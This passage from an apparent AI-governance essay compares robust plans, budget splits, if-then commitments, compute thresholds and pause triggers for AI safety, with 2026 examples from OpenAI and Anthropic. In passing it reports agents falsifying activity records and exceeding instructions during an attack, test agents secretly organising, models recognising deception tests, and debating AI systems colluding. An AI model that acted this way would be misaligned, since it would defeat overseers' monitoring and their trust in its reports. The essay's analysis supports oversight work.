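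They therefore recommend resilience, the capacity of a society to deal with harm, which it builds by acting before the harm occurs. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay divides resilience policies into four groups:

- general protections for society, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- technical and institutional capacity, such as research funding, transparency rules and expertise in government
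- defences that help on either view, such as early warning systems, reports of harmful events and protection for whistleblowers
- measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, such as promoting competition and open models

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that resilience is important against diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

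The fourth group is a bet that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing cautiously, with readiness to change course, but an open release is irreversible. Open releases of the most capable models don't meet Narayanan and Kapoor's own standard that policies should remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions are wrong. Much of the fourth group is easier to reverse. For example, a government that regrets appointing several competing regulators can merge them.

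Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 405*, has a "no regret" list of his own, for people who are unsure when powerful AI will arrive:

- independent organisations to measure and evaluate AI
- government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy
- investment in chip factories and electricity generation
- better security at the leading AI developers

These policies are "no regret" only in a loose sense. Strictly, a no-regret plan is the best available in every future. The invented incident-reporting system from earlier, worth 6 or 5 when the best alternative was worth 4 or 3, meets that standard. R is useful in both futures but doesn't meet it, because it falls 3 short of the best plan in each. A policy that does some good in every future may still use money and staff that could have done more good on other work.

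Clark's list also shows that a policy can be robust to one crux but not another. Chip factories are useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2040. But anyone who shares Bostrom's 2014 guess that slower hardware progress would be better could regret them in every future on the list.

### Are these policies too weak for the worst futures?

Clark himself thinks so. He asked in March 2025 whether his list would be enough if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027, and answered "almost certainly not". Short timelines might call for measures that people would regret if the forecasts were wrong:

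- Security strict enough to make work at an AI company very unpleasant. It would slow progress, and companies might later abandon it.
- Compulsory outside testing before release, which could provoke the kind of opposition that California's SB 1047 met.
- Public demonstrations of how people could misuse AI. If the danger never materialised, audiences might ignore later warnings, and a demonstration might also give someone the idea.

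A robust plan need not be mild, although the objection is right about a policy that consists only of things everyone already agrees on. Suppose ordinary security at an AI company is worth 5 in a normal future and −100 in a future where someone steals a dangerous model. Very strict security is worth 1 in the normal future and −20 if someone attempts the theft. The largest regret is 80 for ordinary security and only 4 for strict security, so strict security is the minimax regret choice.

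A strategist using minimax regret would choose strict security even if the chance of an attempt were one in a million, whereas one maximizing expected value would choose it only if the chance were above about 5 percent. Minimax regret can thus be too extreme as easily as too weak. To avoid both errors, strategists need at least a rough idea of how likely the worst futures are, so they still have to address the cruxes.

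Robustness may also be the wrong goal for people who think the present course is unacceptable. Lempert and colleagues give the examples of entrepreneurs who will risk a great deal for a fortune, and leaders who believe their people have suffered a serious injustice. Similarly, some people in AI safety think nearly every available plan ends in catastrophe. They have little reason to want a plan that does about as well as the others, and might reasonably prefer a long shot.

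### If no middle course is any good

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025), found serious faults in the AI 2027 forecast and recommended robust plans. To show how little the data constrained forecasts, titotal drew six curves that could each fit METR's time horizons if one could plausibly argue for ignoring some of the points. Depending on the curve, AI would write software better than any human by mid-2026, in the early 2030s or never. One curve levelled off at a time horizon of 10 hours, which METR's estimates have since passed. But titotal had chosen that ceiling arbitrarily, and a curve with a higher one would still fit.

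The critique ends by recommending plans "robust to extreme uncertainty" and warning against actions that could go badly wrong if the forecast is mistaken. Eli Lifland, one of the AI 2027 forecasters, mostly agreed in a comment on titotal's post, but he thought the advice was hard to follow without at least a vague idea of how likely the possibilities are. The funder's example supports his point, since R is the better choice when the court has a 1 percent chance of intervening and a worse one when the chance is 10 percent.

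*The practical value of flawed models* raises the more basic problem that good robust plans may not exist in AI governance. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go straight into state politics or try to work with the current administration, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. Doing a bit of both may be ineffective on either timeline.

Suppose F and S are as before, but the only compromise is a plan M that yields 4 whether progress is fast or slow. M's largest regret is 6, compared with 7 for F and 9 for S, so M is the minimax regret choice. Yet whatever the chance of fast progress, either F or S has an expected result at least 1.5 higher than M's. In a case like this, relying on a poor forecast would be better than choosing the compromise.

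The best reply is that a field doesn't have to make the same compromise as one person. If results are proportional to effort, splitting the field's effort equally between F and S yields 5.5 in either future, which is better than everyone choosing M. Individuals can specialise in one future and let others cover the other. This works only if somebody tracks how many people are preparing for each.

The response to titotal also observes that doing nothing is a bet, and that most people react too little to AI progress. It is right that staying in one's job rests on assumptions about the future as much as leaving does. Its examples, such as saving less for a few years or leaving a computer science degree to work on alignment, are hedges that most people could recover from. The case is weaker for governments, because a false alarm can lose them trust they will need later.

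### Who pays for a plan that helps everyone?

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' published policies for severe risks concentrate too heavily on prevention. The policies specify tests, release decisions and limits on use, but provide little for coordinating a response when prevention fails. Mengesha calls this a "robustness gap", where robustness means that institutions keep working when their assumptions fail. Narayanan and Kapoor call a similar property resilience.

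Even very good prevention leaves a lot for those institutions to do. If a safeguard stops 99 percent of serious failures and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Mengesha thinks the next dollar may do more good if it goes toward preparing to respond, but doesn't conclude that companies should spend less on prevention.

Companies have little reason to spend that dollar. They bear the burden of slowing down, keeping staff on standby or revealing how they would act in a crisis, while the benefits go to everyone. Vague plans also leave them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Uncertainty about danger also makes cooperation harder. In the climate experiments that Mengesha cites, players who didn't know where a catastrophic threshold lay stopped contributing enough to avoid it, although they wanted to cooperate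 and understood the stakes.

Mengesha's solution is a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority:

1. An independent panel writes a set of scenarios, such as a model that escapes its developer's control but can't improve itself.
2. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans that state what they would do and what would prompt them to do it.
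3. The registry compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
4. Exercises and real incidents lead to better scenarios.

This is quite similar to robust decision making, with people in place of the computer. An exercise about agents of unknown origin might have shown before July 2026 that Hugging Face and OpenAI had no quick way to work out whose agents were attacking. It would have helped Australia less, because OpenAI took so long to notice the breach.

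Mengesha acknowledges that the registry could fail. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios, companies might file plans they can't carry out, and everyone might feel safer than they are. Regular exercises would reduce the problem of unworkable plans. Choosing the right scenarios is harder, since even the 2025 warning about groups of agents didn't single out isolated test agents that secretly organise.

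### Do robust plans suit only people with moderate views?

R has the best expected result only if the chance of fast progress is between 33 and 57 percent, so a funder who is confident either way will see it as a waste. The following table gives the expected results for two such funders.

| Plan | Funder who is 90% sure of fast progress | Funder who is 90% sure of slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| F | 9.2 | 2.8 |
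| S | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| R | 6.9 | 6.1 |

If each has their own money, one can back F and the other S, and neither needs R. If they must agree on one plan, R is the only one both would tolerate. Laws, technical standards and incident reporting usually require this kind of joint decision, since a country can't have one reporting law for people with short timelines and another for everyone else. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds a political reason, which is that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that those people can reasonably reject.

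Confident people also have some reason to become less confident. The speedup that METR reported in November surprised even the AI Futures Project. If a funder is 90 percent sure of fast progress but learns that such confident forecasts have been right only half the time, they should choose R. But they shouldn't become less confident merely because others disagree, since the others may have worse evidence.

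### Could a plan that looks safe do more harm than good?

The calculations so far assume that people know whether a plan helps or harms in each future. But Narayanan and Kapoor write that the effects of AI policies are uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction". Incident reports, for example, help developers prevent harm, but they may also show attackers what works. They might also make the public trust AI more, and so speed up its spread. Bostrom had the same worry about a mailing list for computer scientists. Philosophers call an extreme form of this uncertainty cluelessness, which is also the title of a 2016 paper by Hilary Greaves.

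Suppose a plan does 5 units of observable good and has long-run effects that could be anywhere from −100 to +100. The largest possible regret is 95 from carrying it out and 105 from doing nothing, so minimax regret favours the plan. If the long-run effects range from −100 to +80 instead, the largest regret from doing nothing falls to 85, and minimax regret favours doing nothing. The choice therefore depends on the limits of the long-run effects, which nobody knows how to estimate.

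Doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem, because its long-run effects are equally unknown. A better reply is to prefer plans that people can reverse and whose main effects appear soon. This should satisfy most governments and companies, which have to answer for visible effects, but it won't satisfy someone who cares mostly about the far future, for whom the observable 5 units are a tiny part of what matters. An incident-reporting system meets this test well, because a developer that found attackers learning from its reports could stop publishing the technical details and send them only to the people who need them.

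## Can a strategy combine preparation, bets and triggers?

A strategist who can't settle the cruxes can divide the money between preparation that helps in every future and bets on particular futures, and can name in advance the events that would change the split. Choosing those events, and acting when they happen, is much harder than dividing the money, where moderate mistakes do little harm.

### How to divide a budget

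Suppose AI research is equally likely to be automated early or late, and effort has 1.5 times as much leverage if it happens early. Suppose also that returns in each future rise with the logarithm of spending, so that going from $1 million to $2 million helps as much as going from $10 million to $20 million. If future i has probability pᵢ and leverage Lᵢ and receives xᵢ, the funder wants to maximise

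Σ pᵢ Lᵢ ln(xᵢ)

One more dollar for future i adds pᵢLᵢ / xᵢ. If a dollar added more in one future than in the other, moving money would help, so at the best split it adds the same in both. Each future's share of the budget is then

pᵢLᵢ / Σ pⱼLⱼ

In the example, the early future has a weight of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and the late one has a weight of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the best split is 60 to 40.

Ignoring leverage and splitting the money equally would be only as bad for a funder as losing 2 percent of the budget. That is reassuring, because the leverage estimates discussed earlier were very rough. Extreme splits are much worse. For example, putting 95 percent on the early future would be as bad as losing 43 percent of the budget.

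The 60 to 40 split depends heavily on the logarithm, however.

| Returns to spending x | Best share for the early future |
|---|---|
| −1/x (diminish faster than the logarithm) | 55% |
| ln x | 60% |
| √x | 69% |
| x^0.9 | 98% |
| x (don't diminish at all) | 100% |

If returns don't diminish, the funder should spend everything on the future where probability times leverage is highest. Nobody has measured how quickly returns diminish in AI safety. The logarithm also rules out spending nothing on a future, because it makes having no preparation there infinitely bad, which is an exaggeration.

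A small donor may be right to back a single future even if returns diminish. Suppose other people have already spent $50 million on each future. The best division of $105 million would be $63 million for the early future and $42 million for the other, so a donor with $5 million should give all of it to work on the early future. Backing a single future may also be right when a project has a high minimum cost, since funding half a laboratory may achieve nothing.

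The model also assumes that work for one future is useless in the other. If a quarter of the money spent on the early future were equally useful in the late one, the early share would rise from 60 to 80 percent. If 40 percent were, it would rise to 100 percent. Some people in the field defend a focus on short timelines by arguing that work done in a hurry is more useful in a slower world than slower work is in a fast one. Preparation such as incident reporting is even more clearly useful in both futures, which is a good reason to fund it before dividing the remaining money between bets.

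### Who should specialise?

Ord's argument for broad timelines is mostly about how the whole community should divide its work. His 80 percent interval for the arrival of transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038. No single career suits that whole range, but in a field of 1,100 people, 660 can specialise in preparing for early arrival and 440 for late arrival.

Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive reduces the value of slow projects less than people often assume. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and that there is a one in five chance of transformative AI arriving sooner, so the book keeps about 80 percent of its value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. He also suspects that the field has gone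 beyond hedging against early transformative AI and is betting on it.

That suspicion is hard to check because nobody counts how many people base their work on each timeline. Funders are in the best position to find out, since they could ask applicants when their projects would stop being useful.

### Parts that fail together

A portfolio protects people only if its parts fail for different reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time, where disaster requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single safeguard.

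Even a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit of adding more safeguards. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a flaw that defeats every safeguard, and otherwise each fails independently 10 percent of the time. Two safeguards reduce the chance of disaster to about 2 percent, and adding another eight only reduces it to about 1 percent.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. They found almost all the same weaknesses in three cheap techniques: training on people's ratings, training on an AI's ratings, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. All three could fail, for example, if a model learned to deceive early in training or if judging an answer was nearly as hard as producing it. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human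 judge, which may expose deception but fails if they collude. Representation engineering changes a model's internal signals directly, so it isn't vulnerable to collusion, but it might fail if the model became deceptive early in training.

The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. Nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model, let alone in combination with the other technique. The general point still applies to strategy. Monitoring, incident reports and outside investigations all rely on activity records, so falsified records could weaken all three protections. Agents falsified some of these records during the Hugging Face attack. A funder who splits money 60 to 40 between early and late futures faces a similar risk if both portions depend on the same companies choosing to cooperate.

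### Plans with a sell-by date

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for planning water management in stages when the future is uncertain, and illustrates it with the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands. For each possible action, planners estimate a "sell-by date", when the action would stop meeting their objectives. This date varies between scenarios, but a rough estimate is enough, such as "probably within 50 years, at the earliest 40 and at the latest 60".

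Planners then draw a map of the possible sequences of actions, similar to a metro map. In an illustrative example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Action B would meet the targets for only about five more years before planners had to switch again. Actions A and D would last the whole century in every scenario, and C would in all but one. Someone who prefers C can choose it and accept that they may have to switch later.

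Planners using the method also choose what to monitor (signposts) and the values at which they will change the plan (triggers). If a signpost reaches a trigger value, they might make a small correction or, if the plan's main assumptions have failed, start again.

This suits preparation for AI agents well. Suppose a company's staff can check 1,000 alerts a day about its agents' behaviour. They now get 100, and alerts grow tenfold a year, so staff will reach their limit in a year. If an automated replacement takes four months to build, work has to start after eight months, when there will be about 460 alerts a day. The company can make 460 the trigger, without having to forecast the date. If alerts grow more slowly, the trigger comes later. If they grow faster, the replacement will be late, so a cautious company would choose a lower number.

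There is limited evidence that such plans work better than others. Haasnoot and colleagues tested their planning method in a simulated world, and they acknowledge that such a method can't be proven in the short term, or from one plan with nothing to compare it to. An AI company could learn much faster than a water authority, because its measures stop being adequate within months.

### If this capability, then that safeguard

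The best-known triggers in AI safety are if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky describes in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). They take the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", and the company delays development or release if the safeguards aren't ready. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A company could release such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to get that help, and could store it only where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it.

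People can accept the same commitment without settling their disagreement about timelines, because it requires strong safeguards only once a given capability appears. Someone who expects the capability next year thinks the commitment will soon require those safeguards, while someone who expects it in 50 years thinks it will require little beyond regular testing until then.

Testers can't prove that a model lacks a capability, because a better prompt or new tools might reveal it. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with safeguards becoming compulsory when tests show that the capability is near. He also accepts that early commitments might include an escape clause for companies that a less careful rival is about to overtake. The clause is understandable, but it would release companies from their commitments in the kind of race that makes those commitments necessary.

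If-then commitments work less well for harms that build up through many small incidents. Those include much of the damage that millions of agents might do, so agent identification and incident reporting shouldn't wait for a dangerous-capability test.

### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI's original framework had four levels of risk, and a model could be developed further only if its score, after safeguards, was below the top level, "Critical". On 7 August 2026 the company decided that its upcoming model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response, which was also a reaction to the Hugging Face attack:

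- a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release
- a hold on the largest planned training run of that kind
- stricter isolation for work involving Astra
- monitoring whenever Astra used tools, at a cost of about 20 percent of the computing power being monitored

The trigger did some good, because OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence without waiting for proof, much as Karnofsky's buffer would require. But OpenAI also said it would revise the framework, most of which dated back to 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September, five weeks after the warning. The release may have been consistent with the original rule if the safeguards had lowered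 the model's score enough, but outsiders could not judge that from the August announcement.

Rewriting a threshold just as a model reaches it looks bad, but it isn't always wrong. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that if companies had written if-then commitments in 2020, signs of deceptive behaviour in models would already have triggered a pause, and it proposes that companies act as though they had. But people in 2020 knew less about which signs were dangerous, and Karnofsky expected many early tests to look ill-conceived within a year or two. A fair compromise would let companies propose new thresholds, with the old ones staying in force until an outside body approved the change.

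OpenAI paused again in September, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions. It said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The company later said the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. Outsiders can't check a company's confidence, so a good trigger also needs a measurable condition for starting again. In the same period, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Holding back a finished model is easier to verify, since anyone can see whether it is on sale.

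Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, though no incident had triggered the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

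Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Both men could be right, because six weeks may cost Anthropic a good deal commercially while its other research continues, and with it most of the progress towards dangerous capabilities.

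Other measures would gain more time by the same group's estimates.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| No use of a new model for capabilities research for 14 days | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| The same, for 60–90 days | 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
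| Capabilities research limited to 15% of computing power from January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion" |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, but the estimate assumes it would continue throughout a period of very rapid progress. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. Larsen and Dean (2026), whose *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* is the source of the last row, consider even a year insufficient unless governments use it to agree on something more lasting. All these figures come from one group that favours a slowdown, and probably from related models, so they could all be wrong together. The ranking is more believable than the numbers, because a limit on all capabilities research clearly restricts more than a delay to one training run.

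*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to assess a risk from the ability to hold back development in response. A trigger needs both. OpenAI's August warning shows that a company can detect a possible danger and slow down for a few weeks, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has shown that it would stop for a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

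### How a compute threshold ages

Governments have mostly tied their triggers to training compute, a trend they can measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, which is an advantage over testing what the finished model can do.

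The disadvantage is that the threshold stays fixed while the training compute of leading models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, it rises from the European threshold to the Californian one in about 17 months. In three years, a threshold that only the largest model reaches today would cover models trained with less than a hundredth of the leading model's compute. Regulators would then spend much of their time on models that are no longer unusual.

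Training compute thresholds also miss more dangerous models as they age. Better training methods produce the same abilities with less compute, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold. Training compute also doesn't measure inference, which makes the problem worse as inference use grows. A company that launches one agent and a company that launches 10,000 with the same model are on the same side of the threshold, although only the second could have an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

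These definitions affect companies' own rules too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the Californian and European definitions to determine which models it covers. The framework applies mainly to released models and covers internal use only in some cases.

A compute threshold is still useful for deciding which developers must run further tests, but it shouldn't be the only basis for judging which models are dangerous. Legislators can make the threshold go out of date more slowly by letting an agency update the figure, as the European Commission can under the AI Act, and by adding triggers based on inference, such as the number of agents in a single experiment.

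### Building the capacity to regulate

Someone has to update those figures and respond when a model passes them. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments build this capacity before deciding what to regulate. They think transformative AI could plausibly arrive within about ten years, that nobody yet knows how best to govern it, and that competent institutions take a long time to build. They therefore recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, secure ways for allied governments to share information, the ability to test models before release, security standards for model weights, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly.

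The argument about lead times is persuasive. A legislature can pass an emergency law in a week, but it can't hire and train people to test models in that time. Australia's slow response to the Medicare breach suggests that a government without such people can be slow to act. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) makes a similar case for starting now to design ways to slow AI development, because policymakers will otherwise adopt a flawed one in a hurry.

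Winter and Bullock are less convincing about the burdens their measures would impose. They say these would be negligible for companies, but their list includes mandatory testing before release, which could delay a product by weeks. They also argue that if the stakes are this high, almost any measure that slightly improves the odds is worth the burden. That may be true of each measure separately, but it doesn't help a government choose between them when it lacks the resources for them all.

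The value of an option also depends on whether people use it well. Suppose regulatory capacity costs 1 unit to build, there is a 30 percent chance of a danger whose harm it could reduce by 8 units, and a government would always use it properly. Its expected benefit is 2.4 units, well above the cost. If the government would act in time in only half of cases, the benefit falls to 1.2. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the government would misuse the capacity when no danger exists, doing 3 units of harm, the benefit falls to about 1, which no longer justifies the cost. Governments can improve those odds by writing down in advance what would prompt them to act and by letting courts review what they do, so capacity works best together with triggers and is a poor substitute for them.

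### When measurement lags behind capability

A trigger has to come early enough for people to respond. Suppose testers need two months to measure a capability and engineers need six more to build the safeguards. If the capability doubles every d months, the trigger should be no higher than

2^(−8/d)

of the dangerous level. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is 21 percent. If progress turns out to be twice as fast, a trigger at 21 percent leaves only four months, and the safeguards arrive four months late. To be safe at the faster pace, the trigger would have to be at about 5 percent, where it might go off long before any danger.

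False alarms may be worth accepting. If a two-week pause does 1 unit of harm and missing a real danger does 50, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 2 percent. But companies will want much stronger evidence than the public would, because they bear the losses from the pause.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to plans that let a company continue until auditors reject its argument that a model is safe. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make such an argument well for a dangerous model, so weak ones will pass under commercial pressure. He compares waiting for the danger point to braking only at the edge of a cliff. Rivals will also find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, which makes an international agreement harder to reach. He would start slowing AI development now, for example by banning companies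 from using any model less than six months old for AI research.

A fixed waiting period like this is also a trigger, based on a date instead of a capability test. It works even when the tests are poor, but it delays harmless models as much as dangerous ones. Which trigger is better depends on how reliable the tests are. Testers can at least measure cyberattack skills by watching a model try to break into a practice network. But a reassuring result on a test for skilful deception may only mean that the model recognised the test, so a date or a limit on compute is safer in that case.

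Companies can also make pausing the default when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's new monitoring system alerts staff to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly says that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Under rules like these, slow measurement delays the company instead of exposing everyone else to risk. That gives the company a reason to measure faster, provided that someone outside the company decides whether the evidence is good enough.
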